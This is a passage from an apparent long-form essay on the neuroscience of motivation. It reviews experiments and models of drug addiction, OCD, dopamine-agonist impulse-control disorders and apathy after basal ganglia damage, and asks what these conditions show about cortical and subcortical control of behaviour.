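Cocaine raises dopamine without meeting any bodily need. If the cortex learns what to pursue from subcortical signals, a drug that produces those signals falsely should change what people pursue but leave them able to plan. If prefrontal goals control behavior, addiction should look more like a failure of that control. Researchers tested a version of these predictions in rats well before anyone knew what dopamine signals.

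### Rats that worked for an electric current

The psychologist James Olds aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain but, being new to surgery, put it well forward in the forebrain (Norgren, 2015, *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*). When he switched on the current in one corner of a table, the rat kept going back to that corner. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) then showed that rats would press a lever repeatedly for the same kind of current.

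Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that when the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly while looking out of the box, and then lost interest. When it stimulated the back of the hypothalamus, they often pressed it 5,000 times an hour, and at one site in the midbrain the rate reached 7,000. Rates were generally lower at sites closer to the cortex. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate.

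Olds wondered whether the rats were seeking the current or just pressing compulsively in a small box, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. On the first day, their first run took over 100 seconds on average. By the fourth day, the first run took 12 seconds, before they had received any current that day. They evidently remembered the reward and where to find it. In another test, well-fed rats crossed an electrified floor to reach the pedal and tolerated far more painful shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would for food.

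Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, gave 16 thirsty rats a choice between a lever for water and a lever that sent electric current to the brain. Eight almost completely neglected the water, and the same eight later neglected food when they were hungry. When the researchers replayed each rat's recorded pattern of pulses while only the food or water lever worked, the rats pressed for food and water much as usual. The current had not turned off their hunger or thirst, so they must have preferred it to food and water, even though it met no bodily need.

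An electrode excites any fibre near its tip, so these experiments could not identify the cells responsible. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) used light to stimulate only dopamine cells. Mice that could activate their own dopamine cells developed key features of addiction, including compulsive use and relapse.

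### A surge that learning cannot cancel

With a natural reward, the prediction error shrinks as the animal comes to expect the reward, and the value stops rising. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), proposed that drugs prevent this by producing a surge of dopamine, $D$, whatever the animal expects. The error becomes

$\delta = \max\{\,r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now}) + D,\;\; D\,\}$

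which means the larger of the two quantities, so $\delta$ never falls below $D$. Suppose that food and a drug each have a reward of 1, that the drug also has a surge of 0.2, and that nothing valuable follows either of them. The learning rate is 0.5 for both.

| Times received | Error for food | Value of food afterwards | Error for drug | Value of drug afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
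| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 10.75 |

After ten doses, a cost of 5 would deter the animal. After a hundred it would not.

The result depends on the minimum as well as the surge. If the drug only added 0.2 to an ordinary error, its value would stop rising at 1.2, because an expectation of 1.2 would cancel both the reward and the surge. Redish has to assume that no expectation, however high, can cancel the surge. This assumption is plausible for cocaine, which slows the removal of released dopamine.

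In Redish's simulations, each dose gave a reward of 1 and a surge of only 0.025. The drug was attractive at first mainly because of the ordinary reward, but the small surges added up over hundreds of doses. Casual use could therefore turn into addiction without any change in the brain's sensitivity to the drug. When Redish raised the cost, simulated animals cut back on the drug only about half as steeply as on natural rewards. They still refused the drug if the alternative was good enough. Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the drug's value really rises forever, and he got similar results when each dose made dopamine 1% less effective, which keeps the value finite.

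The model predicts that blocking will not occur with drugs. Blocking is the failure to learn about a sound when a light already predicts the reward. With the drug, the error is still 0.2 when the sound is introduced, so the sound should gain value. *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler, 2007) tested this with cocaine but found blocking.

Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, describes another failure of the model. Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value with every dose. The results did not fit this, and fit better with the idea that rats try to keep a certain level of cocaine in the body.

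A later experiment gave the model some support. Jaffe and colleagues suspected that the model applied only to animals that overvalue the drug, so they tested rats with both food and nicotine. All the rats showed blocking for food, and most showed it for nicotine. As Redish had predicted, the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not show blocking for it. The idea that the model applies only to a minority came after the first tests had failed, but this experiment tested it fairly, because the same rats learned normally about food.

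Researchers have also observed the two dopamine surges that the model predicts, one at the cue and one at the drug. But the surges occur in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, so they don't look like a single error signal.

Gambling poses a different problem for the model. *Disordered gambling* points out that the model implies drugs can cause addiction in a way that natural behaviours can't. Redish and colleagues later proposed that gamblers learn from their wins but treat losses as belonging to a different situation, perhaps an unlucky table, so the losses never correct the value of gambling. If so, misinterpreting the situation can keep a value too high even when the teaching signal is normal.

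### Wanting, habit and restraint

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge think addiction comes from a fault in motivation. Rats make recognisable faces when they taste something pleasant or disgusting. Changing their dopamine altered how much they sought a reward but not the faces they made, while changing their opioid signals did alter the faces. Wanting something and liking it therefore depend partly on different chemicals. *Multisystem regulation of reward and addiction* explains the resulting theory, in which repeated use makes the dopamine system overreact to reminders of the drug, so the user wants the drug more and more without enjoying it more.

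Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, repeat William James's story of an alcoholic who said he would run past a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum, although they note that James may have invented him. Someone could want a drink that strongly while accurately remembering how little pleasure the last one gave. In Redish's model the brain has learned the wrong value, while in Holton and Berridge's it may have learned the right value but overreacts to the cue. The two are hard to separate in practice, and Redish says that value in his model is closer to wanting than to liking.

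Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins think addiction involves a shift from planned action to habit. The usual test for habit is to make a reward unpleasant, for instance by pairing cheese with nausea, and see whether a rat still presses the lever for it. After brief training the rat stops, but after long training it often keeps pressing. Cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol seem to speed up this shift. On this account, circuits in the striatum trigger a practised action regardless of whether its result is still worth having.

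Habit doesn't explain how a smoker finds an open shop at midnight in an unfamiliar town, though it could explain why they light a cigarette without noticing. People with addictions also find new dealers, lie to borrow money and hide what they're doing. Redish gives the example of someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs, which is unlikely to be a well-practised routine. He also notes that people crave something in particular, so craving probably requires them to imagine an outcome. In *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021) say that human studies "have not convincingly supported" the shift to habit. As a compromise, they propose that the brain keeps a rigid forecast of where its usual behaviour leads, so that its choices are only partly goal-directed.

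A fourth theory is that drugs weaken the prefrontal cortex, which then can't give enough support to the goal of abstaining. This follows naturally from Miller and Cohen's model. On this theory, someone could give in more often without wanting the drug any more than before.

### The minority that ignores punishment

*Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* describes an experiment by Pelloux and colleagues in which rats sometimes got an electric shock when they sought cocaine. About 80% stopped seeking it and 20% continued. The two groups had taken similar amounts of cocaine, so the amount alone could not explain the difference. The persistent rats had lower serotonin activity in prefrontal areas and lower dopamine activity in the dorsal (upper) striatum. Depleting serotonin in the forebrain made rats with little experience of cocaine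 more willing to risk shocks. Citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin, reduced compulsive seeking in rats with long experience of the drug.

*Rescuing cocaine-induced prefrontal cortex hypoactivity prevents compulsive cocaine seeking* (Chen, Yau and colleagues, 2013) provides direct evidence that prolonged cocaine use weakens restraint. After such use, cells in the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, were harder to excite, especially in rats that kept seeking cocaine despite shocks. Activating the area with light reduced compulsive seeking, and silencing the area increased it.

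But another area of cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex, has the opposite effect. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues found that its cells were unusually excitable in mice that kept activating their own dopamine cells despite punishment, and that inhibiting the area reduced compulsive use. *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli, 2018) reports that connections from this area to the dorsal striatum were permanently stronger in the persistent mice. When the researchers strengthened these connections in mice that had stopped because of the shocks, the mice began pressing compulsively. Weakening the connections in persistent mice reduced compulsive pressing.

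In one such experiment about 60% of the mice persisted, compared with 20% of Pelloux's rats, though the tasks were quite different. The persistent mice may not have wanted the stimulation more to begin with. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, mice that later ignored shocks had been willing to work about as hard for the stimulation as mice that later gave up. Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) reports that Pascoli's mice were genetically identical, and that the researchers could not yet explain why only some became compulsive.

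The changes also occur with a real drug. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022) found signs of stronger connections in the striatum of mice that kept taking cocaine despite the risk of shocks (*Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*). These signs appeared in cells of both the direct and the indirect pathway.

So compulsion can involve too little activity in one part of the cortex and too much influence from another. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Compulsive drug use*, discuss evidence for such an imbalance between the prelimbic and orbitofrontal connections to the striatum. Lüscher, in *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, suggests that the findings may also differ because some experiments study drug seeking and others study drug taking. Either way, compulsion is more than a loss of cortical control. In Pascoli's mice, dopamine stimulation came first, but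 the lasting change that drove compulsion was in a connection from the cortex.

### Choosing something else

In a common test of how much rats value a drug, each dose requires twice as many lever presses as the last. Rats will press more times for cocaine than for saccharin. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let such rats choose between a lever for cocaine and a lever for saccharin, they reliably chose saccharin. Redish suspects that the first test measures habit while the choice engages planning, and that the two systems value cocaine differently. A subset of rats chooses cocaine even when saccharin is available, and these same rats will endure a shock to reach cocaine.

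Company can compete with drugs even more effectively than sweetness. In 2018 Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues trained rats to take methamphetamine or heroin, then let them choose between the drug and a brief meeting with another rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose the meeting, even those that had scored high on a test of addiction-like behaviour. They took more of the drug when the researchers delayed the meeting or punished them for choosing it. *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction* reports a related effect in mice that had learned to prefer a place where they received cocaine. Four 15-minute meetings with another mouse in a different place abolished the preference, but four more sessions with cocaine overcame the benefit.

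People also respond to alternatives. In contingency management, patients earn vouchers or prizes for drug-free urine samples. In a 1994 trial, Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave 40 people with cocaine dependence the same counselling but offered vouchers to only half of them. Of those offered vouchers, 75% completed the 24-week treatment, compared with 40% of the others, and their longest period of abstinence averaged about 12 weeks instead of 6. Someone who can turn down cocaine for a voucher differs from James's alcoholic. Redish's model allows for this, because in it people choose the drug only if its current value exceeds that of the alternative. The model also predicts that vouchers will work less well as addiction progresses.

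Most people with addictions eventually recover. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated in 2011, from a large US survey, that 84% of people dependent on nicotine, 91% of those dependent on alcohol and 99% of those dependent on cocaine would stop being dependent at some point in their lives. The survey could not include people who had already died of their addiction. Recovery was also often slow, and for nicotine it took 26 years for half of the people to recover. Recovery can be much faster after a change of surroundings. About a fifth of American soldiers in Vietnam reported having been addicted to narcotics there, but Lee Robins found that only about 5% of those men became addicted again in their first year or so at home.

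These figures still leave room for real conflict, since many people continue to use a drug after sincerely deciding to stop. The conflict need not be between the cortex and a subcortical drive. People and other animals discount delayed rewards roughly according to

$v = \dfrac{A}{1 + kd}$

where $A$ is the size of the reward, $d$ is the delay and $k$ is the person's impatience. Suppose a cigarette is worth 4, the benefit of not smoking it is worth 10 but arrives five days later, and $k$ is 1 per day. Ten days before the cigarette, it has a value of 0.36 and abstaining has a value of 0.63, so the person resolves not to smoke. When the moment comes, the cigarette is worth 4 and abstaining only 1.67. The person's formula hasn't changed, but the choice has. Addicted people tend to discount especially steeply, and some treatments that help them imagine future events in detail have reduced both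 the discounting and the drug use.

### Trials of GLP-1 drugs

Some patients who take semaglutide or other GLP-1 drugs, which reduce appetite, say they also lose interest in alcohol. If drugs that act on hunger circuits also reduced addiction, that would suggest that subcortical motivation sustains addiction. Chen and Macosko refer to the "recent clinical success" of these drugs in addiction, but controlled trials have given mixed results.

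In 2022 Klausen and colleagues reported a trial of exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, in 127 patients with alcohol use disorder. After 26 weeks, heavy drinking had fallen in both groups, with no significant difference between exenatide and placebo. An exploratory analysis found that the drug helped patients with obesity but seemed to make lean patients drink more heavily. Hendershot and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2025, after giving 48 adults either low-dose semaglutide or placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide drank less in a laboratory test, craved alcohol less and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days. The trial was small and short, and the participants were not seeking treatment.

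The results for smoking conflict too. In a 2021 trial with 84 smokers who also wore nicotine patches, Yammine and colleagues found that 46% of those on exenatide had stopped smoking after six weeks, compared with 27% on placebo. Lengsfeld and colleagues tested a related drug, dulaglutide, in 255 smokers in 2023. After 12 weeks, 63% had stopped on dulaglutide and 65% on placebo. Everyone in that trial also took varenicline, an effective treatment for smoking, which may have left little room for dulaglutide to raise the quit rate. Dulaglutide did prevent the weight gain that often follows quitting.

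Even a clearly positive trial would not show which subsystem the drug acted on. According to Chen and Macosko, hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem have receptors for GLP-1, but so do circuits in the nucleus accumbens and hippocampus, which they place in the learning subsystem. The drug could make alcohol less rewarding, weaken what the brain has learned about it, or do both.

### The drug and the drive

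Addiction supports the view that subcortical signals can determine what the cortex plans for. Stimulating dopamine cells is enough to make mice pursue something useless to their considerable disadvantage, and people who pursue drugs often plan very ingeniously. A weak prefrontal goal explains why someone relapses while trying to quit, but not why the same person spends a week arranging to get the drug.

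But it gives less support to Byrnes's claim that innate drives are in charge. Hunger and thirst are innate drives, and an electrical current overrode both in Rossi and Stutz's rats. Byrnes could reply that the current took over the steering subsystem's output, since he counts the midbrain dopamine cells as part of that subsystem. That may be right, but it shows how powerful the signal is, not what normally determines it. Producing the signal artificially could have much the same effect even if the cortex normally supplied most of the expectations behind it.

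The view that no part is in charge fits Redish's more recent position that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes. One person may overvalue a drug, another may take it out of habit, and a third may wrongly believe that smoking is harmless. The view fits less well with Pascoli's experiment in mice, in which strengthening one set of connections was enough to produce compulsion. But those mice had already spent weeks stimulating their dopamine cells, and strengthening the connections may have been enough only because of that.

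None of these experiments shows whether the false signal has to continue for the behaviour to persist. In basic temporal difference learning, a value falls back to zero once the reward stops, but Redish points out that real animals don't unlearn so simply, and old behaviour can return after it seems to have gone. Researchers could test this by giving persistent mice a lever that no longer stimulates their dopamine cells but still sometimes shocks them. If the mice soon stopped pressing, the signal would still have been controlling them. If they kept pressing for weeks, the strengthened connections from the cortex would be maintaining the behaviour without the signal.

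## What compulsion and loss of initiative show

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may wash their hands until they bleed. *Obsessive‐compulsive disorder*, a 2023 review, describes patients who recognise that the repetition makes no sense but can't stop. Unlike drug use, the washing brings little or no pleasure. If goals in the cortex always directed behaviour, these patients should be able to stop once they judged the washing pointless.

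### Two mouse experiments that seem to conflict

The circuit most suspected of causing OCD is a loop that runs from the orbitofrontal cortex to the lower part of the striatum and back through the pallidum and thalamus. Brain scans of patients tend to show too much activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and this part of the striatum, and successful treatment reduces it. But scans can't show whether the extra activity causes the compulsions or helps the brain compensate for some other fault.

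In 2013 two groups tested this in mice and published their results in the same issue of *Science*. Susanne Ahmari and colleagues used light to stimulate the fibres from the orbitofrontal cortex to the striatum for five minutes a day. The first session had no effect on grooming. Over the following days the mice groomed more and more, even before each day's stimulation, and they still groomed more than usual two weeks after the last session. Stimulating the motor cortex made mice move more but not groom more. In *A Framework for Understanding the Emerging Role of Corticolimbic-Ventral Striatal Networks*, Ahmari's group argues that the stimulation probably changed the connection itself, because striatal cells responded more strongly to the stimulation as grooming increased. Fluoxetine, a common treatment for OCD, reversed both the extra grooming and the stronger response, but only after two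 weeks.

In *Optogenetic Stimulation of Lateral Orbitofronto-Striatal Pathway Suppresses Compulsive Behaviors*, Burguiere, Monteiro and colleagues (2013) used mutant mice that groom excessively because they lack the gene Sapap3. The mice heard a tone and, a moment later, got a drop of water on the head. Normal mice learned to wait for the drop before grooming, but the mutants kept grooming at the tone. When the researchers stimulated the lateral orbitofrontal cortex or its fibres in the striatum, the early grooming stopped. Ann Graybiel, one of the researchers, writes in Scientific American that the effect was immediate, and that the mice still ate normally and groomed when the water came.

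Stimulating connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the striatum produced excessive grooming in one experiment and stopped it in the other. The two teams stimulated different parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, and Graybiel told The Transmitter that neighbouring circuits a millimetre apart can work quite differently. Ahmari pointed out that the mutants' brains are already abnormal and that the two methods may have reached different cells. Timing matters too, since Ahmari's result took days to develop and Burguiere's did not.

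The mutants' fault seems to lie partly inside the striatum. Striatal cells called interneurons normally inhibit the striatum's output cells, but this inhibition is weak in the mutants. Burguiere and colleagues found that stimulating the cortical input compensated for the weakness. *Closed-loop recruitment of striatal interneurons prevents compulsive-like grooming behaviors* reports that exciting the interneurons directly, without stimulating the cortex, cut grooming bouts by 56%, to about the normal level. The cortex can therefore help to hold an action back, but only through a striatal circuit that can fail.

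Neither experiment transfers easily to people. In *Lost in translation*, de Oliveira, Reimer and colleagues (2021) tried Ahmari's procedure on rats from a genetically varied stock and found no effect on compulsive behaviour. The details of the circuit are also in doubt. Many researchers expected compulsions to come from too much activity in the direct pathway, which promotes movement, but *Hyperactivity of indirect pathway-projecting spiny projection neurons promotes compulsive behavior* found the excess activity in the indirect pathway of the Sapap3 mutants. Nobody knows whether a mouse that grooms too much finds it pointless.

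### Is a compulsion a habit?

Gillan and Robbins (2014), in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, argue that compulsions are habits that have become too strong. They suggest that obsessive fears may even develop after the compulsions. A patient who feels driven to wash, and can't see why, may conclude there must be some danger.

In one of Gillan's experiments, people learned to press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist. After long training, the researchers disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the participants. Patients with OCD still pressed the pedal to protect that wrist more than healthy people did. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* describes patients who similarly failed to adjust their behaviour, although they reported that their actions now made less difference to the outcome.

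Other experiments measure planning, usually with a game in two steps. Suppose door 1 leads to the red room 70% of the time and to the blue room otherwise, while door 2 does the reverse. You choose door 1, happen to end up in the blue room, and find money there. If you are planning, you should now switch to door 2, because it usually leads to the blue room. If you only repeat whatever was last followed by a reward, you will choose door 1 again. Researchers describe each person's choices as a mixture:

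$Q = w\,Q_{\text{plan}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{stored}}$

Here $Q$ is the value of a door and $w$ is the weight the person gives to planning. If money in the blue room is worth 1 and the red room is worth nothing, planning gives door 1 a value of 0.3 and door 2 a value of 0.7. Suppose the stored values are 0.5 for door 1, which has just paid, and 0 for door 2. When $w$ is 0.8, door 2 has the higher combined value, 0.56 compared with 0.34. When $w$ is 0.2, door 1 has the higher value, 0.46 compared with 0.14.

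In 2016 Gillan and colleagues tested more than 1,400 people online with a game of this kind. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports that weaker planning was linked most specifically to compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts, rather than to anxiety and depression, whatever the person's diagnosis. This matters because anxiety is common in OCD and could otherwise have explained the finding. The link is a correlation, so it doesn't show that weak planning causes compulsions.

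The two-step game also doesn't show that the habits are unusually strong. Someone who relies on stored values still responds to rewards and will eventually abandon a door that stops giving them, while someone acting from a true habit might not. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* distinguishes forming habits too readily from failing to override ordinary ones, and the game mostly bears on the second.

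A more basic doubt is whether compulsions are habits at all. Cognitive-behavioural therapists usually treat them as attempts to achieve something, such as preventing harm. A driver who fears he has hit a cyclist and turns back to check may have to work out a new route, which is hardly an automatic response to a familiar situation. He may think it very unlikely that he hit anyone, yet find the alarm unbearable until he has looked. Voon, Baek and colleagues (2015), in *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance*, found that patients planned less than healthy people when playing for rewards, but shifted towards planning when trying to avoid losses. The purpose of most compulsions seems closer to avoiding losses than to winning rewards. The habit account probably explains part of OCD, perhaps the rituals patients have repeated for years, better than it explains how a compulsion starts.

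### Electrodes in the loop

Between 1 and 3% of people have OCD at some point in their lives, and about a tenth of patients get no adequate relief from any combination of therapy and drugs. Some of these patients receive deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver regular pulses of current. *Effectiveness of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant OCD* (Dufault, Potvin and Patry, 2026) found significant benefits in both randomised and non-randomised studies, lasting at least 30 months. *Pallidal alpha activity is an electrophysiological biomarker of symptom severity* reports a response rate of 50 to 70% and an average symptom reduction of 40%.

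The studies are small. Thavarajasingam, Vishnu K. and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder*, could pool only 296 patients from 28 studies. Most of these studies counted a patient as a responder if symptoms fell by at least 35%, and the share of responders ranged from one of ten patients in one study to all five in another. In 2021 NICE, which advises the health service in England, judged the evidence too weak to recommend the treatment.

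If one site worked much better than the rest, that might indicate where the fault is. Dufault and colleagues found that the benefit varied more than twofold between sites, but Thavarajasingam and colleagues, who searched for studies only up to 2022, found that the site didn't predict who would respond. Since the current also reaches passing fibres, electrodes in different places may act on the same pathway. *Mechanisms of DBS* reports that at two of the common sites, patients did better if the current reached a tract from the prefrontal and cingulate cortex to the subthalamic nucleus. In an ongoing trial, researchers stimulated several sites in each patient before choosing where to leave the electrodes. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that the first four patients felt better at once when the current reached certain sites, some in the cortex and some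 beneath it, and that the best site differed between patients. We should expect both findings in a closed loop.

*Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation* notes that stimulation near the ventral striatum can raise mood and energy immediately, while OCD symptoms may take months to improve. Too much stimulation can make patients impulsive, raise their sex drive and reduce their need for sleep. Choi and Olson (2026) report that aiming the current at fibre tracts mapped in each patient improved OCD symptoms independently of changes in mood, so the treatment does not seem to work only by making people more cheerful.

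Of the four kinds of control, OCD is mainly a failure of releasing, because an action gets through although the patient doesn't endorse it. If a false alarm drives the action, motivating has failed too. Ahmari's mice show that the problem can start with activity from the cortex, and the Sapap3 mutants suggest that it can start in the striatum. In people, the evidence supports a fault in the loop but doesn't show where it starts.

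### A drug that changes what people want

Parkinson's disease kills the midbrain cells that supply dopamine to the movement system. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs such as ropinirole and pramipexole that activate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex so much that it damages their lives, often with no history of such behavior.

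Daniel Weintraub and colleagues looked for these problems in 3,090 patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they interviewed patients chosen at random from clinics in the United States and Canada, and a drug manufacturer supported the study. MDedge reports that 17% of patients taking agonists had at least one current disorder, compared with 7% of those not taking them.

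| Disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

Doctors don't prescribe agonists at random, so patients who take them may already have differed from the others. But two other studies make it more likely that the drug is responsible. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found that the risk rose with the dose. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, followed 156 patients in Luxembourg for two years and found that the disorders became more common among those taking agonists. Doctors also prescribe agonists for restless legs and some pituitary tumours, and some of those patients have developed the disorders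 too, so Parkinson's disease can't be the whole cause.

The behaviour usually fades when patients stop taking the drug, which is strong evidence that the drug was sustaining it. In 2008 Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues followed up 15 patients after an average of 29 months. Twelve had stopped taking the agonist or greatly reduced it, and 10 of the 12 no longer met the criteria for a disorder. The group as a whole was taking more levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, so these patients had recovered without giving up dopamine treatment. *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that most of the behaviours were more common in people taking agonists than in those who had stopped. However, some patients become anxious and crave the drug when they stop.

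These prescriptions come close to an experiment no ethics committee would allow, in which researchers give healthy adults a drug to find out whether it makes them gamble away their savings. A doctor changes one chemical signal in an adult with settled tastes and decades of knowledge, sometimes raises the dose, and later stops the drug. How much roulette matters to the patient changes, even though they know the odds equally well before, during and after treatment.

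One explanation is that the drug hides disappointments, because it keeps activating the receptors during the dip in dopamine that normally follows one. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues found that Parkinson's patients learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones when they were on dopamine medication, and the reverse when they were off it. Suppose a bet wins £1 40% of the time and loses £1 the rest of the time. If $\kappa$ is how strongly the person learns from disappointments compared with pleasant surprises, the learned value $V$ settles where

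$0.4\,(1 - V) = 0.6\,\kappa\,(1 + V)$

With $\kappa$ at 1, $V$ is the bet's true average, −0.20, but with $\kappa$ at 0.5, $V$ is +0.14, so the bet feels worth making even though it loses on average.

This explains gambling better than binge eating, which involves no obvious loss for the drug to mask. The drug may also make tempting things more attractive without new learning, or weaken restraint. *Linking brain activity during sequential gambling to impulse control in Parkinson's disease* found that dopamine medication reduced the coupling between a frontal area and the subthalamic nucleus, which helps stop actions. Patients with impulse-control disorders also lost another connection of this kind.

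The fault is mainly in motivating and probably also in teaching. It begins when the drug imitates a signal that normally comes from beneath the cortex, although the drug also reaches receptors in the cortex. The signal doesn't specify what to want, since one patient shops and another gambles while taking the same drug. Personality and circumstances presumably determine what each patient wants. More than four in five patients on agonists had none of the four disorders, and patients in the Spanish study who developed problems were more likely to have been impulsive before they became ill.

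### People who stop starting things

In 1981 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues began to describe a much rarer condition. Their first patient had suffered brain damage after a wasp sting, and others had survived carbon monoxide poisoning. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later reported eight patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides, particularly the pallidum. The patients had lost almost all drive, but their intellect was largely intact and they had few or no movement problems.

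Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a 19-year-old woman in Corsica whose parents left her on a bench one morning for a short rest and found her still there after sunset. Another day she got badly sunburnt because she didn't move when the shade of her umbrella shifted. Such patients usually do what someone asks them to do properly, but stop when the prompting stops. A professor with damage to the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, could sit in silence opposite his neurologist for as long as nobody spoke to him. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he answered that he hadn't been thinking about anything. He wasn't bored, anxious or sad.

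Their intellect is almost intact. The professor's memory and concentration were normal, but in a card-sorting test he hadn't found the first rule after 50 attempts. Some patients also develop compulsions. One of Laplane's patients felt he had to count until he reached a multiple of nine. Damage to the same circuits can therefore remove most of a person's initiative and also cause a few pointless actions they can't resist.

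The pallidum seems to be more than a brake, because destroying part of it did not release too much behaviour. In *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois propose that the basal ganglia amplify whichever signal matters at the moment. Without this amplification, no option stands out enough for the person to begin it.

A hand-grip experiment shows more precisely what these patients have lost. *Disconnecting force from money* describes 13 patients who could squeeze harder or more gently on instruction just as well as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease. The prospect of money made them sweat slightly, a sign of emotional arousal, as much as it did the comparison group. Some part of the brain had registered what the money was worth, but the patients didn't squeeze harder for larger sums.

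*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a 41-year-old man, KD, after strokes had damaged his pallidum on both sides. Before the strokes, he was outgoing and loved music. Afterwards, he lost his job and didn't bother to claim unemployment benefit, and when he moved to a new flat he never set up his music system. His IQ was normal and he wasn't depressed. In one test, he had to look at a target that appeared on the left or the right, and only one side paid money. Healthy men looked at targets on the paying side 13 milliseconds sooner than at those on the other side, while KD's times differed by 1 millisecond.

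| KD's treatment | Paying side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 235 ms | 236 ms |
| One dose of levodopa | 211 ms | 238 ms |
| Ropinirole | 183 ms | 208 ms |

Between the two treatments he spent four weeks without medication, and his preference for the rewarded side disappeared. If dopamine had only taught him which side to favour, some of the preference should have remained, so he probably needed the drug in his system to act on what he knew. On ropinirole he also became more talkative and found a job. The same drug causes compulsive urges in some Parkinson's patients, but it helped this man, who had wanted almost nothing. He is only one patient, and he knew he was taking the drug, but expecting a benefit is unlikely to speed up eye movements towards one side in particular.

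*Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism* (Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues, 2017) tested whether patients like KD find effort harder than other people do. The patients it studied had damage to the pallidum and substantia nigra from using the drug methcathinone. Effort put them off no more than it did other people, but rewards attracted them less.

Laplane thought the damage left the frontal cortex underactive, and scans of seven of his patients did show low activity there. Habib thinks it cuts the route by which feelings lead to action. One of Habib's patients had a stroke in the right caudate nucleus but lost his initiative only years later, when a second stroke damaged fibres from the left frontal cortex. The same loop was then broken in both hemispheres, at a different point in each. Oyama, Hori and colleagues (2022), in *Chemogenetic Disconnection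 between the Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Rostromedial Caudate Nucleus*, created a similar pattern in two monkeys by temporarily silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in one hemisphere and part of the caudate in the other. This disrupted the influence of motivation on the monkeys' actions. In another patient Habib discusses, small strokes in the thalamus caused the same inertia. His memory and reasoning recovered within a year but his initiative did not, which is hard to explain if a generally underactive cortex had impaired all three.

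So motivating fails in these patients, meaning that value no longer affects their actions. Releasing also fails unless someone else prompts them. In the pallidal cases the damage starts below the cortex, but damage elsewhere in the loop can have much the same effect.

### A planner with nothing to plan for

Byrnes expects that the game-playing program MuZero would move at random without any reward, but people with this syndrome do nothing, and many say they think nothing. That fits his proposal that a thought needs a good enough score to persist, but it fits Levy and Dubois's proposal about amplification equally well. Under either proposal, being able to plan doesn't seem to give people the motivation to do it. The professor, for example, could answer difficult questions but never asked his neurologist one in seven years.

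*Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes a different group of patients, who talk about their goals and know what they want to do but can't get started. Together, the two conditions suggest that having a goal, caring about it and beginning to act on it can fail separately.

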